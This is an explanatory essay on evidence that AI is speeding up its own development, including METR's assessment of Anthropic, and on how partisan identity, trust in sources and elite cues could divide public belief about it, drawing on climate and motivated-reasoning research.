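# How party, industry and national rivalry shape who accepts evidence of AI acceleration

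## Evidence of AI acceleration and how beliefs about it can divide

AI companies now use their own systems to help build the next ones. Models such as Anthropic's Claude write code, set up experiments and check results for the people training their successors. If this helps enough, each new model should arrive sooner than it otherwise would have and then give more help with the next. Researchers call the strong form of this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI), but they disagree about how strong it must be to qualify.

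Whether AI has begun to speed up its own development significantly is a question of fact, but the answer affects how long governments have to write rules, how much AI companies are worth, and whether the United States or China is ahead. People have often sided with their party, industry or country on other questions with such high stakes. Americans came to disagree by party about climate change, and tobacco companies spent decades funding efforts to cast doubt on the harms of smoking. Beliefs about AI's effect on its own development could divide in the same way, perhaps before anyone has settled the facts.

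Acceleration evidence is any measurement or report that someone offers to show that AI is speeding up AI research and development. The takeoff claim is the stronger claim that self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress has begun or is about to begin. A person can take the evidence seriously and still reject the takeoff claim.

### What the evidence consists of

The best-known measurements concern the length of task that a model can do. They come from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models. METR records how long human experts need for each of a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original study combined three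 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) so that very weak and very strong models could appear on one chart. The tasks range from those that take a software developer one second to those for which experts have eight hours.

METR's older estimate had the time horizon doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the 2026 update, puts the newer pace at about tenfold a year. The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The best models have since reached the limit of what METR can measure, so METR could only put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least" 16 hours.

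Capability indices are a second kind of evidence. An index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, so analysts can follow a trend even after models reach the top score on any single test. The research group Epoch AI publishes the most widely used one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A new kind of model can speed up progress without AI having done any of the research, so faster progress does not by itself show that AI is driving it.

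Evidence for the second finding has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. The third kind of evidence is therefore companies' own figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic reports that Claude writes about 80% of its code, and that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

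These figures measure activity, and it is hard to infer progress from them. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to do so in Kwa (2026). He finds that if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. Output per researcher is also only one input to a better AI model. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review has become the constraint at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of the code.

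Staff surveys provide limited evidence of AI acceleration. In a survey by METR (2026), AI users estimated that AI increased the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times, but METR gives tentative reasons to doubt the size of both gains. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing.

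All of these series on research automation start from the companies' own counts. Anthropic even used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26% figure.

### Why the evidence remains ambiguous

In the same month as the 26% figure, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document that accompanies a release) reported no sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. This is compatible with the 26% figure, because the share of work that Claude leads can rise steeply while the rate at which models improve changes only a little. But readers inclined to alarm and readers inclined to calm can each quote Anthropic in support of their view.

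Economists were cautious too. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues used a series of simple models of how AI may speed up AI research, and judged that the feedback loops are not currently strong enough for a takeoff. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), blame much of the confusion on competing definitions of recursive self-improvement. The technologist Ramez Naam was more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

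On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first outside report on Anthropic's pace to use the company's internal data. METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute (the processing power used in training) and interviews with researchers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) counts about fifteen interviews and notes that METR took no payment, though it did accept free use of Anthropic's models. Most of the METR team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025.

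The margin around that "twice" is wide, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the benchmark part of the case uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which since October 2025 has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, most of which fit the data about as well, give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Bot Mutiny, METR got 1.4 when it pooled the models of all developers. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

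The cause is even less certain. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

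Outsiders cannot retrace most of this reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even for those who saw it, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

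The report strengthened the evidence without settling the question. An independent group did its own analysis, which had not happened with any earlier series on research automation, but the company measured the data and withheld most of it from the public. The public evidence suggests that some acceleration at Anthropic is likely. The factor of two is a best guess, and readers have to trust METR on how much of it is due to AI.

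Informed readers still drew strong conclusions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, works out how much AI must be boosting researchers' labour if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Capability comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so AI would have to speed up algorithmic improvement by perhaps two to three times. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If those two inputs matter equally, the boost to labour has to be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or about four to nine times. Since ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, she arrives at something like ten times today, and calls this very uncertain. Each step is reasonable, but the calculation starts from a doubling of overall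 progress, and the true figure could be 1.3 times.

Evidence about the other companies is more limited. The pseudonymous blog post *2027*, by The Random Archivist, reports that Sundar Pichai of Google said on an October earnings call that AI was already improving the company's training and release speed. The remark contains very little that outsiders can test.

### Three claims that people run together

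Arguments about acceleration usually contain three separate claims:

- AI progress is accelerating.
- The acceleration is dangerous.
- Governments should slow it.

Measurements bear directly on the first claim and much less on the others. The usual argument for the second, which Rodriguez makes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that each round of the loop leaves less time for safety work, such as checking a new model before it starts helping to build the next. Someone who accepts the measurements may still think that safety methods will keep up, or that cures and cheaper goods will arrive sooner and outweigh the risk. The third claim also depends on whether governments can slow AI at all and what would happen if only some of them did.

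People hold these claims in most of the possible combinations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that AI increasingly builds its own successors and that the industry should slow down so that safety work can catch up. A voluntary slowdown by companies stops short of the third claim. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* records that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with his call. Their opposition alone does not show whether they doubt the acceleration, accept it and think it safe, or accept it and want America to get there first. A voter who worries about jobs or electricity prices can also want AI slowed without believing that it is speeding up.

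A poll on regulation therefore cannot stand in for a poll on acceleration.

### What would count as conclusive

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to what its models can do, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version lists two conditions. Overall capabilities must be advancing, or about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's automation of research, rather than more compute or other inputs.

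Anthropic itself judges whether it has met these conditions, and events in the summer of 2026 showed the weakness of that arrangement. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that an unpublished version was less sure and described it as plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

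A test that could satisfy people who distrust Anthropic has to be stricter, requiring an independently confirmed, sustained doubling of pace that is attributable to AI. The doubling should hold under reasonable changes of method, so that the low alternative estimates are no longer near 1.1. It should last at least a year, measured against a baseline that was not unusually slow. Somebody has to show that compute, hiring and new data cannot explain the change. A second group must also be able to examine the evidence, preferably at more than one laboratory, and publish its findings without a company veto.

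METR's assessment comes closer to this than anything before it, with a central estimate of about two, a period of about a year and authors from outside the company. Its largest shortcoming is that nobody else can check the work. It also falls short on method, because the range is so wide, and on attribution, because the 80% is a guess. METR warns that growth in the years before late 2025 may have been unusually low, so doubling that rate may not amount to doubling the fastest sustained rate.

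Passing the test would still not establish the takeoff claim, because the rate of progress could double once and then hold steady. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord finds that capability can grow without limit in finite time only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time.

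### Sorting and the partisan gap

Sorting is the process by which a belief comes to line up with membership of a party, industry or nation. The partisan gap measures the result for parties. It is the share of one party's supporters who hold the belief minus the share of the other's, in percentage points. Both are distinct from a change in overall public opinion, as an invented example shows. Suppose supporters of two equally large parties are asked "Is AI speeding up its own development?", and 60% of each say yes.

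| | Party A: yes | Party B: yes | Average | Partisan gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Later, case 1 | 70% | 50% | 60% | 20 points |
| Later, case 2 | 80% | 70% | 75% | 10 points |

Case 1 is sorting, because the public's average belief has not changed but party now predicts the answer. Case 2 is mostly persuasion, because both parties have moved in the same direction, by 15 points on average. A modest gap has opened because one party moved further.

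Case 1 can occur without anyone changing their mind about AI. Suppose each party has 100 supporters, 60 of whom are believers. If ten believers move from Party B to Party A and ten doubters move the other way, Party A ends with 70 believers and Party B with 50. A survey that interviews different people each time cannot distinguish this from twenty people changing their answers, but one that interviews the same people again can.

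The gap is also hard to interpret without the average. A 10-point gap could come from a move to 80/70, where evidence or events may have persuaded many people, or from a move to 65/55, where the average has stayed at 60. The gap has to be measured separately for each of the three claims, because the same two parties could be at 60/60 on whether AI progress is accelerating and at 70/50 on whether governments should slow it.

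## Why people weigh the same evidence differently: group identity or trust in the source

Two people can read the same report from an AI company and disagree more afterward than they did before. Researchers have two main explanations. One is identity-protective cognition, in which people weigh evidence so as to keep the beliefs that mark them as loyal members of a group. The other, the trusted-source explanation, is that people are trying to get the facts right but trust different sources. Most of the research concerns older American disputes, such as climate change and gun control, and much of it fits both explanations.

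### How group identity could shape the reading of evidence

The argument for identity-protective cognition starts with incentives. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it can matter a good deal to the people around them. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who tells his coworkers that he is anxious about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who tells hers that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Both risk being shunned, so each is better off agreeing with their colleagues. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his co-authors think people do this mostly without noticing, by seeking out and crediting information that suits their group.

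The theory predicts that groups will disagree most about climate change among their best-informed members, because people use their reasoning to defend their group's position and those who reason best can defend it best. If people doubted climate change because they didn't understand the science, the best-informed people in every group should instead come closest to the scientists' view.

The researchers asked a representative sample of 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also tested their knowledge of basic science and their numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. They grouped people by values instead of party. "Hierarchical individualists", who respect social rank and dislike collective interference in people's choices, rated the risk 3.15 on average. "Egalitarian communitarians", who hold the opposite values, rated it 7.4.

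Knowledge made very little difference overall. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation with concern was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy. But better-informed egalitarian communitarians were slightly more worried (0.08) and better-informed hierarchical individualists slightly less (−0.12), so the gap between the groups widened with knowledge. The same happened with nuclear power.

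These correlations are small, and a survey can't show what caused them. People who know more science may also have read more from the sources they trust, which would widen the gap even if no one were protecting a group identity. Kahan and colleagues called their interpretation provisional and asked for experiments.

### The skin cream and the handgun ban

Kahan and three co-authors ran such an experiment in 2013, with 1,111 American adults. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, describe how they gave each participant a small table of results from a made-up study and asked what it showed. For some, the study tested whether a cream helped skin rashes. For others, it compared crime in cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with crime in cities that had not. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding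 of policy data* illustrates the gun-control task with these counts:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The last column, which participants did not see, shows that crime was less likely to rise in cities with gun control. Most people take a shortcut, comparing 223 with 75 and ignoring the cities without gun control, or comparing 223 with 107 and ignoring that far more cities had gun control. Both shortcuts lead them to conclude wrongly that gun control made things worse. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so that the right answer suited liberals in one version and conservatives in the other.

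Of all participants, 59% got the problem wrong. In the skin-cream version, numeracy helped and politics made no difference. Among the most numerate tenth or so of participants, 75% answered that version correctly, but only 57% did so in the gun-control versions, because numeracy helped there mainly when the right answer also suited their politics.

Kahan and colleagues estimated how much more likely people were to find the right answer when it suited their politics. The advantage was 25 percentage points (±10) for people with low numeracy and 45 points (±14) for people with high numeracy. The researchers call this "motivated numeracy". In their account, numerate people stop at a shortcut when it gives an answer they like, and do the arithmetic when it doesn't.

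This finding has not held up well. If it does apply to AI, the people most divided about a time-horizon study would be the engineers, investors and policy analysts who can follow its statistics.

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people read political data in a biased way, but did not find that more numerate people were more biased. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the blog of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether their study was a fair replication. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues tested a modified version of the experiment, on immigration policy, with 746 Western Europeans, fewer than they had planned. They also found the general bias, but no greater division among the highly numerate.

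Researchers disagree on how to classify the best-known replication attempt, Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. (Researchers preregister a study by publishing their plan before they collect data, so that they cannot choose the analysis afterwards to suit the result.) The philosophy paper *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* counts it as a failure to find the effect, while Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count it as mixed. In earlier work by other teams, they counted one successful replication, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results.

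Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters had responded to such failures by arguing that small convenience samples do not represent typical Americans. To meet that objection, Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, and checked with one of the original authors that the panel was good enough. They used the original numbers and covered health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes as well as guns.

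People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy just as much when the answer was unwelcome. On gun control, the topic Kahan studied, the result leaned in the opposite direction from his. Less numerate people were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited their politics, and more numerate people were only 2 points more accurate, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

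Partisan bias in reading data therefore looks real, but there is little reason to expect it to be worst among experts. It may depend more on how hard the data are to interpret. In their conference poster *Motivated Numeracy*, Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) reported that ideological bias dropped significantly when they simplified the numerical problem. Evidence of AI acceleration is hard to interpret, since even METR saw several plausible interpretations of much of what Anthropic showed it.

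### Balanced information about an unfamiliar technology

Guns and climate change were already political when Kahan studied them. For *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), he and other colleagues chose a technology that most Americans knew little about. Participants who read nothing about its possible risks and benefits did not divide by their values. Among those who read a balanced account of both, hierarchical individualists tended to conclude that the benefits outweighed the risks, and egalitarian communitarians tended to conclude the opposite.

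Kahan's nanotechnology experiment is the closest of his experiments to the case of AI. Reading the same balanced pages was enough to divide participants, even though no party leader had told them what to think about nanotechnology. Signals from party leaders can also divide beliefs.

*The Role of Motivated Science Reception and Numeracy*, by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel, cites the experiment as an example of motivated reasoning about science. But the result doesn't require a motive to reach a particular conclusion. A participant who has long believed that industry hides the hazards of its products has grounds to take the paragraph on risks seriously, while one who has long believed that campaigners exaggerate those hazards has grounds to discount it. Their views would diverge even if both were honestly trying to work out whether nanotechnology is safe.

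### Why most experiments fit both explanations

In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (2019), James Druckman and Mary McGrath concluded that most of the existing data could not distinguish identity-protective cognition from distrust of the source. Someone who wants an accurate view of the climate still has to decide whom to believe, and if they think climate scientists are unreliable, it is reasonable to give those scientists' reports little weight. Both explanations therefore predict that a conservative who distrusts climate scientists will reject their reports.

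In *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand describe a related problem in the design of the experiments. An experimenter can randomly assign which result a person sees, but not the person's politics or the beliefs that come with it. A table showing that gun control cuts crime suits a Democrat's identity, but it also matches what most Democrats already believed. Even without any group loyalty, people may well recheck the arithmetic when a result contradicts what they know, as a scientist would with a surprising measurement. In two British samples reported in Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel's *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024), people's earlier attitudes to policies for cutting carbon emissions predicted how they judged made-up data on whether such policies work. That could come from a wish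 to be right, a wish to belong, or simply from already having an opinion.

One response is to measure people's prior beliefs and control for them statistically. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand did this in three studies, in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021). Political identity still affected how people reasoned, but greater sophistication did not strengthen the effect. Sophistication did seem to strengthen the influence of prior beliefs, but Stagnaro and colleagues did not find this when they made the same adjustment in their larger sample. In their data, the adjustment reduced the effect of political identity only slightly, from 9.3 points to about 8.

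This remaining effect is the best evidence here for identity-protective cognition. Distrust of a source cannot easily explain it, because participants were asked what the numbers in the table showed, not whether they believed them. Some of the effect could still come from prior beliefs that the researchers' questions missed. Some participants may also have read the table correctly and given their side's answer anyway. Even if identity explains all 8 points, the bias is modest, and trust could still explain much of any larger division.

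### How honest readers can move apart

A small calculation shows how far trust alone can divide people. Suppose two readers each think there is a 30% chance that AI is speeding up its own development, and a company then reports that this is happening. Each reader assigns their own probability *t* to the company reporting the truth. Otherwise, they assume it says what suits it and claims acceleration 90% of the time, whether or not the claim is true.

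If AI really is accelerating, the company will say so with probability *t* + 0.9(1 − *t*). If it isn't, the company will say so with probability 0.9(1 − *t*). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then gives the reader's new belief:

new belief = 0.3 × [*t* + 0.9(1 − *t*)] ÷ {0.3 × [*t* + 0.9(1 − *t*)] + 0.7 × 0.9(1 − *t*)}

One reader trusts the company a good deal (*t* = 0.8) and the other very little (*t* = 0.2).

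| | Trusting reader | Distrustful reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of the report if AI is accelerating | 98% | 92% |
| Chance of the report if it is not | 18% | 72% |
| Belief before the report | 30% | 30% |
| Belief after the report | 70% | 35% |

Neither reader wants a particular answer, and both use the same formula correctly. The distrustful reader's view barely changes because that reader thinks a company of that kind would probably have made the claim even if it were false.

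If trust in AI companies lined up exactly with party, a pollster who asked "Is AI speeding up its own development?" would find a partisan gap of 100 points, even if nobody had reasoned badly. Everyone in the trusting party would say yes, because they would consider it 70% likely, and everyone in the other party would say no.

More evidence of the same kind can temporarily widen the gap between the two readers. If a second company independently makes the same report, and each reader trusts that company as much as the first, the trusting reader rises to 93% and the distrustful one to 41%. The gap grows from 35 points to 52. It closes only after many more independent reports. With ten, the distrustful reader would reach 83%.

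Repeated reports from one company do much less to change a reader's mind. Suppose the distrustful reader is unsure only whether the company is always truthful or always self-serving. A second report then raises that reader's estimate from 35.4% to 35.9%. Anthropic can therefore publish new figures every month without changing many sceptics' minds, even if they are open to evidence.

The main weakness of the trusted-source explanation is that the calculation does not explain where *t* comes from. A reader may distrust a company because it has made inflated claims before, because it profits from being believed, or because people on the reader's side dislike its founder. In that last case, group identity would still affect how the reader weighs the evidence, because it would determine whom they trust before they look at any.

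### An experiment on trust in ChatGPT

Researchers can get closer to an answer by changing what people think of a source while keeping its instructions the same. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) did this with ChatGPT in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing. Each participant had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

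Before the conversation, participants saw one of four things:

- no message
- a general warning that AI systems can be biased
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed
- the same partisan warning, with facts about the political donations and remarks of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was likely to oppose

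On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning, 0.93 among those who saw the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 among those who saw the longer one. The longer warning cut ChatGPT's persuasiveness by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning made almost no difference, so people were reacting to the suggestion that ChatGPT favoured the other side rather than to the idea of bias itself.

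People discount a source they believe to be slanted, as the trusted-source explanation predicts. Two further results support that explanation. The warning did not have a significantly larger effect on strong partisans or on people who especially dislike the other party, although it should have if they were defending an identity. It also made participants harder to persuade when their mistaken belief went against their own party's line. For example, Republicans who favoured rent control could give up that view without threatening their identity as Republicans, but they were still harder to persuade after hearing that ChatGPT leaned left.

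The transcripts point towards group identity instead. After the longer warning, people wrote more and argued back more, though they were no more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this comes closest to motivated reasoning, in which partisan conflict prompts people to look for counterarguments. But an honest sceptic who has just learned that an adviser may be biased would also ask harder questions, so the arguing is weaker evidence for group identity than it seems.

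ChatGPT still had most of its influence even after the stronger warning. But the participants discussed economics in a single brief session, and ChatGPT had no obvious stake in rent control, while an AI company has one when it reports on its own progress.

### Separating the explanations for AI

An experiment could separate the two explanations if it measured trust before showing anyone evidence. Researchers would ask members of opposing groups how likely they think it is that AI is speeding up its own development, and how far they trust Anthropic, METR and other sources. They would then show the same report to people from different groups who had given the same answers to both questions. If trust explains the division, these people should change their estimates by the same amount. If the changes still differ by group, and the difference reverses when the report finds no acceleration, trust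 in the source is not a sufficient explanation.

Kahan's table would be a useful addition. It could have rows for research teams with and without AI coding agents, and columns for the number of projects that finished early or late. Participants would only be asked to interpret the numbers, so they would have no source to distrust. Paying them for correct answers would help show whether they had misread the table or just given the answer that favored their side.

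Such a test can detect identity-protective cognition only if the belief in question already marks membership of a group. Kahan and colleagues stressed in 2017 that positions on very few factual questions ever do. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, for example. Belief in AI acceleration may not yet mark anyone as a loyal Democrat or Republican either. If it doesn't, a null result today would be weak evidence of what the same test would find if it later did.

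The two explanations call for different remedies. If distrust is the problem, it helps to give sceptics a source they have reason to believe. Suppose that both readers in the worked example trust an outside auditor as much as the trusting reader trusts the company (*t* = 0.8), and that the auditor confirms the company's report. The distrustful reader's confidence rises from 35% to 75% and the trusting reader's from 70% to 93%, which cuts the gap between them from 35 points to 18. METR's assessment of Anthropic was a step in this direction, although Anthropic's redactions limit how much it can persuade people who do not already trust METR.

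If people are protecting an identity, better evidence alone will persuade them much less, and partisans may come to see the auditor as on the other side. In their 2012 paper, Kahan and colleagues recommended changing what it means socially to accept the evidence, by using communicators from different cultural groups and presenting policy responses that don't threaten any group's values. A conservative who hears about acceleration from another conservative, along with a response that doesn't require new federal regulation, would have less to lose by believing it.

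A messenger from the listeners' own side could persuade them whether their doubts came from group identity or from distrust of the source, because people also tend to trust those who share their values. The messenger's success would therefore not show which explanation was right. For AI, it is better to start with an audit of the companies' figures, since the public still cannot check most of the evidence and distrust of those figures is often reasonable. A sympathetic messenger might persuade people to accept the figures without making them any more reliable.

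## How party leaders' cues divided beliefs on climate change and COVID-19

Few Americans read climate reports, and fewer will read METR's assessment of Anthropic. Most people learn about such findings from politicians and commentators, some of whom they trust much more than others. An elite cue is a signal from a party leader, official or prominent commentator about what members of their group should believe. People can learn from these cues which sources to trust and which beliefs their side expects them to hold.

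Americans divided by party over both climate change and COVID-19 after party leaders disagreed in public. The partisan gap took about ten years to reach 20 percentage points on climate change, but only about two months to come close to that on COVID-19.

### How a leader's view reaches the public

The political scientist John Zaller set out the standard account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that people usually form opinions on public affairs by taking in arguments from the news and keeping the ones that seem to fit their existing loyalties, rather than by reasoning from first principles. When a pollster asks, they answer with whatever comes to mind. They can screen out the other side's arguments only if they know which side those arguments come from, and they learn that from leaders' cues.

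On a question of fact, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Party leaders start to say different things about the question.
2. News outlets report the disagreement, and the public learns which party holds which view.
3. Partisans who follow politics closely adopt their own leaders' view.
4. The belief becomes a badge of party membership. Less attentive supporters pick it up, and anyone who doubts it among friends pays a social price.

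The process can stop at any of these steps. If leaders agree, for example, journalists have no party disagreement to report.

Zaller's theory also predicts that when both parties' leaders say the same thing, the most attentive people in both parties should be the most likely to believe it. When the leaders disagree, the most attentive people in each party should be the furthest apart. Dan Kahan predicted a similar pattern for climate change, but he attributed it to people using their reasoning skills to defend their group. In Zaller's account, attentive people don't need such skills to end up further apart, because they have heard more from their own side.

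Leaders and followers would also agree if voters chose leaders who already shared their views. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people to see whether their policy views or their choice of politician came first. Voters mostly chose a politician first and then adopted that politician's policies, and seldom did the reverse. His evidence concerns policy positions, and people may be less free to follow a leader on factual claims, which events can contradict.

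Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020), in *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, give two reasons why people follow party leaders. A trusted politician's opinion is a useful shortcut for people who know little about a subject, and adopting it reaffirms their party identity. The first reason fits the trusted-source explanation and the second fits identity-protective cognition, so we can't tell which explanation applies just by showing that people follow cues. They add that cues matter most on new and difficult issues where people depend on the news for information, and AI acceleration fits that description. But according to *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021), cues are often unreliable, and voters may follow them mechanically, with little regard for accuracy.

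### Climate change, 1994 to 2010

Global warming reached the national agenda in the United States in the late 1980s. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) describes how conservative foundations, think tanks and politicians organised against climate science in the early 1990s, with fossil-fuel companies as allies. Party leaders split more openly after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994. The new majority attacked the work of mainstream climate scientists and promoted a few contrarians, while Democratic leaders largely repeated what the main scientific bodies said.

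The split had little chance to spread for several years, because climate change faded from national politics after the Kyoto conference in December 1997. It barely came up in the 2000 presidential campaign. When it did, Al Gore called for urgent action and George W. Bush questioned the evidence. Media attention rose again from 2004 and soon far exceeded its 1997 peak.

The sociologists McCright and Dunlap tracked public opinion using Gallup's environment poll, which interviews about 1,000 adults every March. One question asked whether the effects of global warming had already begun. The table shows the share who said yes, with gaps calculated from unrounded figures.

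| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| 2003 | 60% | 42% | 18 points |
| 2005 | 64% | 41% | 22 points |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 33 points |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points |

The share of all adults who said yes fell only from 54% in 2001 to 50% in 2010, but the gap between the parties nearly quadrupled, so opinion divided along party lines much more than it shifted overall. Democrats accounted for most of the widening up to 2008, as their share rose by 15 points while the Republican share fell by 7. Over the next two years, the share fell by 13 points among Republicans and 6 among Democrats.

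Politicians were far more divided than the public. In 2007 the political magazine *National Journal* asked members of Congress whether it had been proved beyond reasonable doubt that human activity was warming the Earth. Of the 41 Democrats who answered, 95% said yes, compared with 13% of the 31 Republicans. The gap was 82 points, while Gallup's gap among the public that year was 24. The samples were small and the question was more demanding than Gallup's, but a difference this large fits the view that leaders divide along party lines before voters do.

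Zaller's prediction about attentive people also holds up fairly well. McCright and Dunlap combined all ten years of polls and split the respondents by education and by how well they thought they understood global warming. These are the shares who said its effects had begun:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No college degree | 59% | 40% | 19 points |
| College degree | 79% | 45% | 34 points |
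| Understand it less than "very well" | 62% | 44% | 18 points |
| Understand it "very well" | 79% | 37% | 42 points |

Neither education nor self-rated understanding measures attention directly. A Republican who claims to understand global warming very well may have read the science or listened to many hours of talk radio. But differences in where people get their news would explain the pattern without assuming that educated people are worse at weighing evidence. Stagnaro and colleagues' results give little support to that assumption.

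McCright and Dunlap also checked whether people had changed party instead of changing their minds. Slightly fewer people called themselves Republicans in 2010 than in 2003, and those who did were a little older, richer and more conservative. These changes were small, and the partisan gap kept growing in 2009 and 2010 even though Republicans were slightly more liberal than in 2008. McCright and Dunlap conclude that most of the shift was a real change of belief. They are probably right, although Gallup interviewed different people each year and so could not follow individuals.

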